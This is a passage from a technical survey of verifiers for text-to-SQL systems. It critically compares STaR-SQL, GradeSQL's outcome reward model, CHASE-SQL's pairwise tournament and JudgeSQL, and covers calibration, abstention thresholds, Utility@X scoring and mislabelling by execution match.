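He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *STaR-SQL*, applied the method to SQL. Their generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes out its reasoning before each query. They sampled eight solutions for each of 7,000 Spider training questions, fine-tuned the generator on the solutions whose queries passed execution match, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. They trained a verifier on both the correct solutions and the wrong ones, which earlier self-training methods usually discarded.

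Their verifier is a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number. A sigmoid function turns this number into a score *p* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a correct solution and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

On Spider dev, a single solution per question was correct 75.0% of the time, and majority voting was correct 78.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.6% when the verifier chose from 16 solutions. The 86.6% figure may be slightly optimistic, because He and colleagues did most of their evaluation during development on this set and report the best results they observed. Their verifier also scores the reasoning together with the query, so it has more information than a verifier given only the SQL.

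The company Contextual AI used a similar reward model, with 32.8 billion parameters, in the system that led the BIRD leaderboard in February 2025, according to a hosting service's page titled *Contextual-SQL Reward Model*.

### Labelling candidates by running them

*GradeSQL* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in more detail and tests several design choices. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2026) is a rewritten version with the same figures and a section on the work's limitations. Its stated aim is to adapt an existing kind of model to SQL rather than invent a new one.

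The generator is OmniSQL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Its developers built it for text-to-SQL with a set of 2.5 million synthetic examples, which *OmniSQL* (2025) describes. For each training question, it writes 32 candidates with enough randomness that they can differ. The database *D* then runs every candidate *x*, and the label depends on how its result compares with that of the reference query *x\**:

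- **Yes** if Exec(*x*, *D*) = Exec(*x\**, *D*)
- **No** if the query runs but Exec(*x*, *D*) ≠ Exec(*x\**, *D*)
- **No label** if the query fails to run, in which case it leaves the training set

This is execution match with a third case added for failed queries. Tritto and colleagues compare results as sets of rows, as BIRD does.

For the customer question, one training example might look like this, in the format that the developers show on the page for their released verifier, *GradeSQL-7B*:

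```
Question: How many customers ordered in 2025?
CREATE TABLE orders (
    order_id number, -- example: [101, 102]
    customer_id number, -- example: [1, 2]
    order_date text, -- example: ['2025-02-03', '2025-06-18']
    PRIMARY KEY (order_id)
);
How many customers ordered in 2025?
SQL: SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date LIKE '2025%'
Is the SQL correct?
```

The label is No because this query returns 4 and the reference returns 3. A second example with `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` in the query and the rest of the prompt unchanged would be labeled Yes. The two prompts differ only in the word `DISTINCT`, so to get both right the model has to connect that word with the wording of the question. The prompt doesn't include either query's result, and the sample values in the schema don't show that customer 1 ordered twice.

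### The training data

BIRD's training set has 9,411 questions after Tritto and colleagues removed 17 duplicates. Generating 32 candidates for each question gives 301,152 queries, but the labelled set contains only 82,640. Failed queries can't account for such a large gap, because OmniSQL-7B gets nearly 64% of BIRD dev questions right with its first query. Most likely, identical queries count only once.

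Of the 82,640 labelled candidates, 58.63% are correct. The corresponding set for Spider has 50,073 candidates, 69.40% of them correct. Both shares are below the generator's accuracy on the dev sets (63.89% and 82.40%). Removing repeats would lower the share of correct candidates, since a generator tends to repeat a correct query more often than any particular wrong one.

The generator may also have been trained on the questions used to train the reward model. A hosting service's page, *OmniSQL-7B* (2025), mentions human-labelled Spider and BIRD data among the model's training material. If so, some of the candidates come from a model that has already learned the reference queries, and its mistakes on these questions may differ from those it makes on an unfamiliar database. Cobbe and colleagues also sampled from a generator on its own training problems, but they had trained it for only two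 passes over those problems.

Tritto and colleagues also made a balanced version of each set, with equal numbers of right and wrong candidates for every question. If a question had six right candidates and two wrong ones, they kept two of each. This left 30,686 examples for BIRD and 17,834 for Spider.

In the full set, a model can predict many labels just by telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between candidates for the same question, as the first section explained. Balancing each question separately prevents this, because every question then has as many Yes labels as No labels, and the question alone doesn't help predict the label.

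### What the model never learns from

Neither version of the training set includes queries that fail to execute. Tritto and colleagues explain that failures are trivial to detect, which is true if the system runs the query. But the score may not reveal them. A query with `COUNT(DISTINCT custmer_id)` looks almost the same as the correct one, and a model trained without examples of misspelled columns could easily score it highly. A system that uses such a verifier should therefore run each candidate, or at least have the database check it for errors, before relying on the score.

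The balanced set also leaves out every question on which the candidates were all right or all wrong. If OmniSQL-7B had used the plain count in all 32 candidates for the customer question, there would be no correct candidate to pair them with. All 32 would be dropped, and the reward model would never learn from this question that the plain count is wrong. On BIRD dev, 19.4% of the questions have no correct candidate among the 32, so the balanced set probably excludes a sizeable part of the training data for this reason.

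This does little harm to selection, because no verifier can find a correct query among 32 wrong ones. It matters more when the system has to accept or reject a single answer. The previous section described generators that repeat the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. Balancing removes these mistakes from the training data, unless the same mistake also appears on other questions that the generator sometimes answers correctly.

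All the examples also come from a single generator, so the model doesn't learn from mistakes that only other generators make.

### Training the verifier to write Yes or No

The verifier starts as a copy of an existing language model, which in the main experiments is OmniSQL-7B again. Changing all of its weights would be expensive. Tritto and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction made of two much smaller matrices:

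*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With *r* = 16, *B* is 4,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The listed settings for *GradeSQL-7B* are *r* = 16 and *α* = 64, so the correction is multiplied by *α*/*r* = 4.

The model learns to write the label as the next token after the prompt. If *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ are the tokens of the prompt followed by the label, the loss is

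−Σ log P(*z*ᵢ | *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ₋₁)

with one term for each token. The last term is the one for the label. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" the remaining 0.2. If the label is Yes, this term is −log 0.8 = 0.22. If the label is No, it is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and training pushes the probability of "Yes" down for prompts like this one.

Tritto and colleagues' loss formula sums over the prompt as well as the label. A prompt can have several hundred tokens and the label has one, so most of the loss would come from predicting the schema, the question and the query. Many training programs leave the prompt out of the sum, and theirs may do the same. If it doesn't, the verifier learns to predict text and correctness together, the combination that helped Cobbe and colleagues.

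The listed settings also include 50 passes over the training data. Cobbe and colleagues used only one, and their version that makes a single estimate at the end, as GradeSQL does, still overfit quickly. After 50 passes, a model will probably give scores very close to 0 or 1, even for queries it has little basis to judge.

### Reading the score

When the verifier is in use, the system gives it the same prompt without the label and looks at how strongly it favours each of the two words. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and the exponentials of the logits are proportional to the probabilities. Suppose that for the `DISTINCT` query the logit is 2.1 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No". Counting only these two words, the score is

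e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^0.7) = 8.17 / (8.17 + 2.01) = 0.80

If the plain count gets 0.9 for "Yes" and 1.6 for "No", its score is 0.33. The system ranks the `DISTINCT` query first and returns 3.

The example code in *GradeSQL-7B* computes the score slightly differently, using the probability of "Yes" among all the tokens in the vocabulary. This makes hardly any difference once the model has learned to write only "Yes" or "No". But the code also sets the score to 0 whenever the model answers "No", so the plain count would get 0 instead of 0.33. If the model answered "No" for every candidate on a hard question, they would all tie at 0 and could not be ranked. The experiments may have used the full probability, but anyone who copies the example code should change this.

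Tritto and colleagues describe the scores as offering "fine-grained calibration", but their experiments don't test calibration. They measure only how often the highest-scoring candidate is correct, which depends solely on the order of the scores.

### Testing the design choices

Tritto and colleagues compare versions of the verifier by having each choose from 32 candidates per question. In most of the tests, OmniSQL-7B generates the candidates. On BIRD dev, its first candidate is right 63.89% of the time, majority voting over the 32 candidates is right 66.95% of the time, and the main version of the verifier gets 68.90%. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of several versions built on OmniSQL models.

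| Verifier | BIRD dev | Spider dev | Spider test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, balanced data (main version) | 68.90 | 84.53 | 87.47 |
| 7B, full data | 68.64 | 84.42 | 86.63 |
| 14B | 69.23 | 85.01 | 87.84 |
| 32B | 68.19 | 84.23 | 86.91 |

One percentage point on BIRD dev is about 15 questions. All the runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary if someone trained the same verifier again, and differences of a few questions may be due to chance.

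OmniSQL-7B answered four more BIRD dev questions correctly when the data was balanced. Tritto and colleagues also tried balancing with six other models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, and five of them did slightly worse on BIRD dev. On Spider test, five of the seven models improved, by up to 1.07 points. Balancing removes the shortcut of recognising hard questions, but it also discards more than 60% of the examples, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Matching the full set's accuracy with so much less data is still useful because training takes much less compute.

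The choice of starting model made a modest difference. With the full data, accuracy on BIRD dev ranged from 66.88% for a two-billion-parameter Granite model to 68.64% for OmniSQL-7B. The Granite verifier did no better than majority voting, which needs no training. On Spider dev, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 82.30% of the time, slightly less than the 82.40% from taking the first candidate, though it reached 84.11% with balanced data. Tritto and colleagues conclude that ORMs train reliably across model families. That seems fair for most of the models they tried, but a developer should still compare a new verifier with majority voting before using it.

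### Predicting a word or adding a classifier

Tritto and colleagues trained a second verifier from OmniSQL-7B that outputs a number instead of "Yes" or "No". Like the verifier in STaR-SQL, it has an added layer that produces the number, and it is trained with binary cross-entropy. It scored 66.95% on BIRD dev, the same as majority voting. The version that predicts a word got 30 more questions right. It led by 1.3 points on simple questions, 3.0 on moderate ones and 2.8 on challenging ones, though the last gap is only four questions.

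Tritto and colleagues explain this by arguing that writing a label captures semantic correctness better than classifying does. The mathematics makes that hard to accept as it stands. If *a* is the logit for "Yes" and *b* is the logit for "No", the score over the two words is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

which is the sigmoid of *a* − *b*. So once the model gives almost no probability to other words, the label's term in the loss is the same binary cross-entropy that the classifier uses.

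The difference must have another cause, possibly the added layer's starting point. That layer normally starts with random weights and has to learn what a correct query looks like in the model's internal representation, while a model that predicts a word can start from what it already associates with answering "Yes" to a question. The word-predicting model may also benefit from learning to predict the prompt, if the loss covers it. Or the classifier may have needed different training settings. STaR-SQL's verifier used an added layer and improved accuracy by 11.6 points over a single solution, so the design can work, at least with a weaker generator and with the reasoning included in what it scores.

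### Larger verifiers

A 14B verifier got five more BIRD dev questions right than the 7B version, and the 32B version got 11 fewer. On all three test sets, the 14B model was best and the 32B model was worst. Tritto and colleagues also tried the 7B verifier on candidates from the 14B and 32B OmniSQL generators. It chose a correct candidate on 69.04% of BIRD dev questions with the 14B generator and 69.30% with the 32B one, so it still worked with generators larger than itself.

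Perhaps more surprisingly, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the full data, reached 68.12%, against 68.58% for its 7B counterpart. If judging a query required working through its logic, the larger model should have a clearer advantage. The small gap would make sense if the models rely on coarse heuristics, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their arithmetic verifier, because a small model can learn OmniSQL's typical mistakes about as well as a large one. Wrong labels would also explain it, since they limit every model trained on them. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The 32B model may have done worse only because the training settings suited smaller models.

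Richardson found that a prompted judge, which has only its general knowledge of SQL to work from, should be at least as strong as the generator (see the previous section). However, training on tens of thousands of labelled examples of one generator's work can make up for a verifier's small size, as long as that generator stays the same or nearly the same.

### Showing the verifier the query's result

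If the system is going to run a query anyway, getting the result takes little extra computation, so it seems natural to include it in the prompt. Tritto and colleagues tested this with a verifier trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the prompts contain the question and the schema. They use "data" to mean the rows that the candidate returns, which for the plain count would be the single number 4.

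| Added to the question and schema | Simple | Moderate | Challenging | All of BIRD dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query | 72.86 | 63.36 | 53.79 | 68.19 |
| The query and its result | 73.08 | 62.50 | 50.34 | 67.73 |
| The result only | 72.76 | 59.48 | 51.72 | 66.75 |
| The query, its result and detailed instructions | 72.65 | 59.70 | 51.32 | 66.72 |

Adding the result to the query reduced the number of correct answers by seven. This is too small a drop to show that results do harm, but there was no sign that they help. Adding detailed instructions reduced the number by about another 15, perhaps because a model that learns the task from thousands of examples doesn't need it explained.

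The verifier given only the execution result beat the first candidate by 2.9 points. Most of that gain probably comes from avoiding empty results, because a simple rule that prefers queries which run and return at least one row gets 66.04%. Majority voting, which compares the 32 results with each other, gets 66.95%. It worked as well as the trained model that looked at each result by itself, and it needs no training.

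The reason may be that a result is informative only to a reader who has some idea of what it should be. In the customer question, the mistake is visible from the missing `DISTINCT` in the query but not from the result of 4. In Venkat and Anjali's example of the chemical sites, an employee might realise that 2 is far too low, but a verifier trained on BIRD has no information about that organisation. The telecom judge in the previous section had a similar problem when it misclassified valid letter codes in the results as errors.

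A verifier that doesn't need the result can score a query before the database runs it, which helps when queries are slow or expensive. It also keeps the returned rows out of the model's prompt, though the schema there still includes a few sample values from each column. This saves less than it seems to, because the system still has to catch queries that would fail, and the verifier wasn't trained on those.

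## Choosing among candidates, and accepting or rejecting one query

Choosing among candidates needs only the right order, while accepting or rejecting a single query also needs scores that are comparable across questions, as the first section explained. One way to see the difference is to split the score, on a log-odds scale, into two parts:

*s*(*q*, *x*) = *a*(*q*) + *b*(*q*, *x*)

Here *a* reflects how likely the generator is to get a question right and is the same for all of that question's candidates, while *b* reflects how one candidate compares with the others. Accepting a candidate depends on both, but choosing among candidates depends only on *b*, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which one is highest.

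A verifier can do well at one task and fail at the other. Suppose a generator writes five candidates for an easy question, four of them right, and five for a hard question, only one of them right. Two verifiers give these scores:

| | Easy, four right | Easy, one wrong | Hard, one right | Hard, four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Verifier B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

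Verifier A, which only distinguishes the easy question from the hard one, has an AUROC of 0.80 over the ten candidates. Verifier B ranks a correct query first for both questions, but its AUROC is 0.36, worse than guessing. With a threshold of 0.5, Verifier B would reject every query for the easy question and accept every query for the hard one.

Verifier A's problem occurs in practice. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer to a general-knowledge question is right. When the classifier chose among several answers to one question, it did about as well as majority voting and stayed far below Pass@N. Its AUROC among answers to the same question was 0.650 for one model and 0.637 for another, 0.07 to 0.24 below its overall AUROC, depending on the dataset. The classifier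 was mostly separating questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a separate measure for this, within-question discrimination, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. The further apart two scores were, the more often the higher one belonged to the right answer. So when two candidates have nearly equal scores, there is little reason to trust their order, even if both scores are high.

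### Best-of-N with an outcome reward model

Tritto and colleagues tested every selection rule on the same 32 candidate queries per question, all generated by OmniSQL-7B. The execution filter prefers queries that run and return at least one row. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

| Method | BIRD dev | Spider dev | Spider test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, no selection | 63.89 | 82.40 | 84.02 |
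| Execution filter | 66.04 | 82.79 | 85.14 |
| Majority voting | 66.95 | 83.75 | 85.47 |
| Outcome reward model | 68.90 | 84.53 | 87.47 |
| Pass@32 (ceiling) | 80.57 | 91.68 | 93.29 |

A single query was correct on 980 of the 1,534 BIRD dev questions, and a perfect selector would have been correct on 1,236, an available gain of 256 questions. The reward model's choices were correct on 1,057, which is 77 more than a single query and about 30% of the available gain (5.01 of 16.68 percentage points). Voting achieved 18% of that gain. On 179 questions, the generator had written a correct query but the reward model chose a wrong one. The reward model achieved 23% of the available gain on Spider dev and 37% on Spider test.

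The improvements on BIRD dev and Spider test are statistically significant, but the one on Spider dev is not once Tritto and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons.

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.33% on BIRD and 2.10% on Spider. These figures don't appear in the main results, but they match the relative improvements over the execution filter on the two dev sets (68.90 is 4.33% more than 66.04). On BIRD dev, the lead in percentage points is 2.86 over the filter and 1.95 over voting, the stronger of the two simple methods.

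The lead over voting is 30 questions, of which 12 are simple, 15 moderate and 3 challenging. At 32 candidates, the lead is 3.2 points on moderate questions and 2.1 on challenging ones, although Tritto and colleagues say the gains are largest on challenging queries. The set has so few challenging questions that these figures are weak evidence for or against that claim.

### Adding more candidates

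The same experiment covers every number of candidates from 1 to 32. The table below shows some of the results on BIRD dev, and its last column gives the share of the available gain that the reward model recovered.

| Candidates | Majority voting | Reward model | Pass@N | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.41 | 66.04 | 68.84 | 43% |
| 4 | 65.32 | 67.34 | 72.82 | 39% |
| 8 | 66.95 | 68.51 | 76.14 | 38% |
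| 16 | 66.95 | 68.77 | 78.49 | 33% |
| 32 | 66.95 | 68.90 | 80.57 | 30% |

With four candidates, the reward model beats voting over 32. This may be the study's most useful result for a system that can train a verifier, since generating 28 fewer queries per question saves a lot of computation. Tritto and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison leaves out the resources needed to train the verifier, but a busy system can spread these over many questions.

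They also conclude that the reward model keeps improving as the number of candidates grows and gets closer to the ceiling, Pass@N. The first claim is only weakly true. Going from 8 candidates to 32 adds 0.39 points, or six questions, and the reward model had already reached 68.90% with 22 candidates before dipping to 68.51% with 29. The second claim is wrong for BIRD dev, where Pass@N rises by 4.43 points, or 68 questions, and the gap grows from 7.6 points to 11.7. Spider test supports their conclusion a little better, because the reward model gains 0.65 points there while the ceiling rises by 1.81.

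Extra candidates help so little because of the questions they make solvable. On those 68 questions, the generator wrote no correct query in its first eight attempts and at least one in the next 24. A correct query that rare usually competes with several different wrong ones. Suppose that wrong queries get scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a correct query beats a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time. If its score *t* has density 4*t*³, which fits that figure, the chance that it beats all of *k* different wrong queries is

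∫₀¹ 4*t*³ · *t*ᵏ d*t* = 4 / (4 + *k*)

This gives 80% against one wrong query, 57% against three and 36% against seven. Some of the 68 may also be wrong queries that match the reference result by chance, and a good verifier should not select those.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

An outcome reward model scores each candidate separately, so it doesn't have to identify how they differ. In *CHASE-SQL*, Pourreza, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare two candidates and pick the correct one. They argue that a model has nothing to compare when it sees one candidate and too much to keep track of when it sees many.

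To build the training data, they generate candidates for questions with a known reference query, group them by result, and pair a right query with a wrong one for the same question. Each example contains the question, its hint, both queries, and the parts of the schema that either query uses. They shuffle the order of the two queries so that the model can't learn to prefer whichever comes first. If every candidate for a question is wrong, they show the generator the reference query as a hint so that it writes a correct one. This keeps hard questions in the training data, whereas GradeSQL's balanced set drops them.

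The system chooses an answer by running a tournament. It compares every pair of candidates twice, once in each order, and gives the winner of each comparison a point. Using only one order lowers accuracy by roughly 2%. If two candidates return the same result, the one in the first position gets the point automatically.

In the shop example, six of eight candidates might return 3 and two might return 4. Each of the six gets 5 points from comparisons within its own group, and each of the two gets 1. If the model always picks the plain count, the two wrong queries gain another 12 points each and finish with 13, while the other six stay at 5, so the system returns 4. With only two groups, the one that wins more than half of the comparisons between them has the higher average score, regardless of group size. The method can therefore overturn a correct majority as easily as a wrong one.

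Pourreza and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 21 candidate queries for each BIRD dev question, seven with each of three prompting methods. Selecting a query by comparing candidates in pairs gave the right answer on 73.01% of the questions, compared with 68.84% for majority voting. A perfect selector would have reached 82.79%. A model that ranked all the candidates in one prompt reached only 65.51%.

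The selector was a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash. On pairs with one right and one wrong query, it picked the right one 71.01% of the time. Larger models without this training did worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 63.98% (the text also gives 58.01%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60.21%. An accuracy of 71% can be enough to beat voting by four points because a correct query doesn't have to win every comparison. The selector compares it with each wrong query twice, and other correct candidates can win in its place.

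Pairwise selection recovered 30% of the gap between voting and the ceiling, while the reward model of Tritto and colleagues recovered 14% of the corresponding gap in their experiment. This is only weak evidence for comparing in pairs, because the pairwise selector was trained from a different model and its candidates came from three prompting methods, which probably made them more varied. An experiment that trained both kinds of verifier from the same model and ran them on the same candidates would be much more convincing.

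Comparing pairs also takes more computation. A full tournament among 21 candidates requires 420 comparisons, minus those between queries with identical results, while a reward model would need to produce only 21 scores.

Bai, Tao and colleagues (2025) object to both methods in *JudgeSQL*. They argue that a model that outputs only a score has no reasoning steps to draw on, scores inconsistently, and has trouble with queries that mean different things but return similar results. They also object that the *CHASE-SQL* tournament makes equivalent queries compete with each other and ignores how many candidates agree.

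Their own judge also compares two queries, but it sees the results of both and writes out its reasoning before it picks one. They train it in two stages:

- GPT-4o gets a pair along with the right answer and explains why that answer is right. Bai and colleagues discard explanations that contradict the label, and train a smaller model to imitate the rest.
- The smaller model then learns by reinforcement. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the right query and follows the required format, and 0 otherwise.

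To choose an answer, the system first groups the candidates by result, so that equivalent queries aren't compared with each other. It then combines the judge's preferences with the generator's confidence, which it estimates from how often candidates agree. Bai and colleagues report that this was more accurate and faster than a full tournament.

Part of their criticism of separate scores applies to their own judge. Their training pairs always come from groups with different results, and the final choice is between groups, so the judge never learns to distinguish two queries that return the same result on the available database. Counting agreement also has the same weakness as voting, because a generator that repeats a wrong query creates a large group.

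A pairwise judge can't decide by itself whether to show an answer. If every candidate is wrong, one of them still wins.

### GradeSQL-7B as an accept-or-reject check

Shukla and colleagues tested whether GradeSQL-7B could do this second task. They gave it 1,521 generated queries, about one for each BIRD dev question, over 11 databases that weren't in its training data. It accepted queries that scored at least 0.50. Its accuracy was 57.46%, its AUROC was 0.583, and its F1 score was 61.87%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted queries that are correct, and recall, the share of correct queries that the verifier accepts.

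The percentages reported for each database are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts. The numbers below are calculated from those percentages and reproduce the overall accuracy and F1 exactly.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 525 | 347 | 872 |
| Wrong queries | 300 | 349 | 649 |
| Total | 825 | 696 | 1,521 |

The generator's queries were right 57.3% of the time (872 of 1,521). Accepted queries were right 63.6% of the time, and rejected ones half the time. To raise accuracy by six points, the system would have to withhold 46% of its answers, including 347 correct ones.

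A rule that accepts every query would make 872 correct decisions, and GradeSQL-7B made 874. The rule would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 57.3%, for an F1 of about 72.9%, which is 11 points higher than GradeSQL-7B's. This gap reflects F1 as much as the verifier, because F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so a rule that accepts everything can score well when most queries are correct. Shukla and colleagues used GradeSQL-7B as the baseline for their own method, whose F1 of 66.47% is also lower than the rule's.

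There was only about one query per question, so nearly every comparison behind the AUROC of 0.583 is between queries for different questions. The AUROC therefore doesn't contradict the Best-of-N results, which depend only on how queries for the same question are ranked. Like Verifier B, GradeSQL-7B is better at choosing among candidates than at accepting or rejecting a single query, though its AUROC is at least above 0.5.

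The results also suggest that GradeSQL-7B's scores aren't comparable across databases. It accepted 72% of the generated queries for the debit card database, where 43% were correct, but only 42% for the California schools database, where 67% were correct. Its AUROC ranged from 0.633 on Formula 1 data to 0.369 on superheroes. The superhero figure is imprecise because that set has only 31 wrong queries, but AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the 11 databases.

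Shukla and colleagues also gave the verifier the 1,534 reference queries, and it accepted 62.84%. Some of the rejections may be right, since many BIRD references are wrong, but the acceptance rate is hardly higher than the 60.2% for correct generated queries. The verifier was also far stricter on some databases than others, accepting 79.84% of the reference queries about superheroes and 41.57% of those about California schools.

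The balanced training set may explain part of the problem, because training on it does not reward the verifier for learning *a*(*q*), how likely the generator is to get a question right. This doesn't harm the choice among candidates, but it leaves the verifier without much of the information it needs to accept or reject a single query.

The scoring method may also matter. The published example code sets the score to 0 whenever the model answers "No", which would leave all 696 rejected queries tied. The yes-or-no decisions alone would give an AUROC of 0.570, so the scores added very little. If the test used that code, ranking queries by the full probabilities might work better, though the counts in the table would stay the same.

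### Turning scores into probabilities

A system can often correct scores that are consistently too high or too low if it has some questions with known answers. Richardson measured this for the prompted judges described earlier.

| Score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by text | 0.675 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o | 0.770 | 0.319 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 | 0.031 |

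The separate scores were overconfident. GPT-4o's error of 0.319 means its scores differed from the actual share of correct queries by about 32 percentage points on average. If the scores were too high at every level, they averaged about 0.77, while only 45% of the queries were correct.

The combined score comes from a logistic regression on GPT-4o's score *g* and Claude's score *c*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*g* + *w*₂*c*))

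Richardson fitted the three weights on one part of the questions and computed *p* for the rest. If a judge gives 0.8 to queries that are right half the time, the fit lowers that score towards 0.5. The same correction would work for a single judge, so the improvement in calibration probably comes mostly from the fitting. The improvement in AUROC comes from having two judges that make different mistakes, because rescaling one judge's scores can't change their order.

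Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a verifier can separate correct queries from incorrect ones. A verifier that gave every query a score of 0.451 would have almost no calibration error on these questions, but its scores would give no basis for choosing one query over another. The fitted weights also depend on the generator's accuracy, so the same judges' scores will need new weights if the company switches to a generator that is right 80% of the time.

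### Answering only some of the questions

A system that can decline to answer must balance coverage, the share of questions it answers, against selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both.

Richardson split the questions in half, used one half to set a threshold meant to keep selective risk below a target, and tested it on the other half. Without abstention, about 55% of the answers would be wrong.

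| Target risk | Questions answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

These figures are for a combined score. The table's label suggests that the score includes every signal in the study, but the abstract attributes the results to the two judges. Agreement between the text of the eight samples couldn't meet any of the targets. Too many queries were wrong even where the samples agreed most, as one would expect from a generator that repeats its mistakes.

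The test half has about 400 questions, so at 27% coverage the system would give roughly 108 answers, 26 of them wrong. It would withhold the other 292 or so, about a third of which would have been correct. At 9% coverage, the 14% risk comes from about five wrong answers, so the true rate could easily be double or half that.

A trained verifier did better on databases in its training data. Richardson trained a small classifier on features such as log-probability, agreement among samples, and numerical representations of the text. With a target risk of 20%, it answered 21% of the questions, against 9% for GPT-4o as a judge and 1% for agreement. It is also cheap to run because it doesn't call a judge model. For a company whose databases rarely change, a few thousand labelled queries could help more than a better judge.

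Averaged over all levels of coverage, the selective risk was 0.340 for this classifier, 0.355 for GPT-4o and 0.413 for agreement. Random scores would give about 0.55. Even a perfect ranking would give about 0.19, because at high coverage the system has to answer questions that it gets wrong. The classifier and GPT-4o are a little over halfway from random to perfect.

### What a guarantee can promise

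A threshold that worked on past questions may have worked partly by luck. Richardson therefore also computed a distribution-free certificate, which holds however good or bad the scores are. With it, the chance of approving a threshold whose true risk is above the target is at most 10%, provided that future questions come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

For example, suppose a system answers 64 questions at one threshold and gets 14 wrong, or 22%. If the true risk were 40%, it would make 14 or fewer mistakes only about 0.2% of the time. If the true risk were 30%, it would do so about 10% of the time. When a system tries 20 thresholds, any of them could pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of accepting a bad threshold to at most 10%, the system accepts a threshold only if so few mistakes would occur at most 0.5% of the time (10% divided by 20) when the true risk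 equals the target. This threshold passes for a target of 40% but not for 30%, even though its observed risk is well below both.

Richardson's results followed the same pattern. Richardson could certify a threshold only for the 40% target, with 16% coverage and an observed risk of 22%. The system would therefore decline about five in six questions, and the guarantee would allow up to two in five of its answers to be wrong. Richardson blames the weak generator and the small number of questions rather than the score. More labelled questions would tighten the guarantee, but they could not certify a risk below the one the verifier actually achieves.

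### When declining to answer is worth it

Alrashed and colleagues tried abstention with a stronger generator and the three checks described earlier: direct critique, back-translation and synthetic execution. The system shows a query's result only if the check accepts the query. Otherwise it tells the user that it couldn't produce a reliable answer, and the user can rephrase the question or ask someone else.

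They also use a score that they call Utility@X, adapted from an earlier benchmark. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *X* points, and declining earns nothing:

*U*ₓ = (correct answers − *X* · wrong answers) / all questions

| Check | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Utility@1 | Utility@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.459 | 0.189 |
| Direct critique | 0.895 | 0.764 | 0.473 | 0.262 |
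| Back-translation | 0.825 | 0.768 | 0.442 | 0.251 |
| Synthetic execution | 0.722 | 0.795 | 0.426 | 0.278 |
| Critique or execution accepts | 0.942 | 0.754 | 0.479 | 0.247 |
| All three accept | 0.592 | 0.831 | 0.392 | 0.292 |

For 1,000 questions, requiring all three checks reduces the wrong answers shown from 270 to 100, but also reduces the right answers shown from 730 to 492. Whether this is an improvement depends on *X*. Showing a group of answers is worthwhile if more than *X*/(1 + *X*) of them are right, which is 50% when *X* is 1 and 67% when *X* is 2. About 58% of the withheld answers are right, so withholding them lowers Utility@1 and raises Utility@2.

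At similar levels of coverage, the verifiers reduce the error rate by quite different amounts:

| Verifier | Coverage | Wrong if it answers everything | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradeSQL-7B, threshold 0.50 | 54% | 43% | 36% |
| Combined score, 40% target | 58% | 55% | 38% |
| All three checks | 59% | 27% | 17% |

GradeSQL-7B removes about 15% of the error rate, the combined score about 31% and the three checks about 37%. The comparison is rough because the generators and questions differ, and because the GradeSQL-7B threshold was fixed in advance, while Richardson chose one using similar questions. Even so, GradeSQL-7B is useful for choosing among candidates but is the weakest of the three methods at deciding whether to show an answer. It also needs far less computation than the others, with one pass through a seven-billion-parameter model, while the three checks together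 take more than 90 seconds per query.

Alrashed and colleagues suggest a penalty of 10 for uses where a wrong answer has very serious consequences. At that penalty, a system does better than one that answers nothing only if more than 91% of the answers it shows are right. Their strictest combination reaches 83%, which gives a Utility@10 of about −0.5.

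## Wrong labels from execution match

Execution-match labels, whether used to train or test a reward model, can be wrong in two ways. A wrong query can return the same result as the reference query by chance, or a correct query can return a different result because the reference query is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

For the customer question, the distinct count is right and the plain count is wrong. But the labels they get depend on which of the two the annotator wrote as the reference query, and on whether any customer in the database ordered twice:

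| Reference query | Repeat customers in the data | Label for the distinct count | Label for the plain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct count | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distinct count | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| Plain count | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| Plain count | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |

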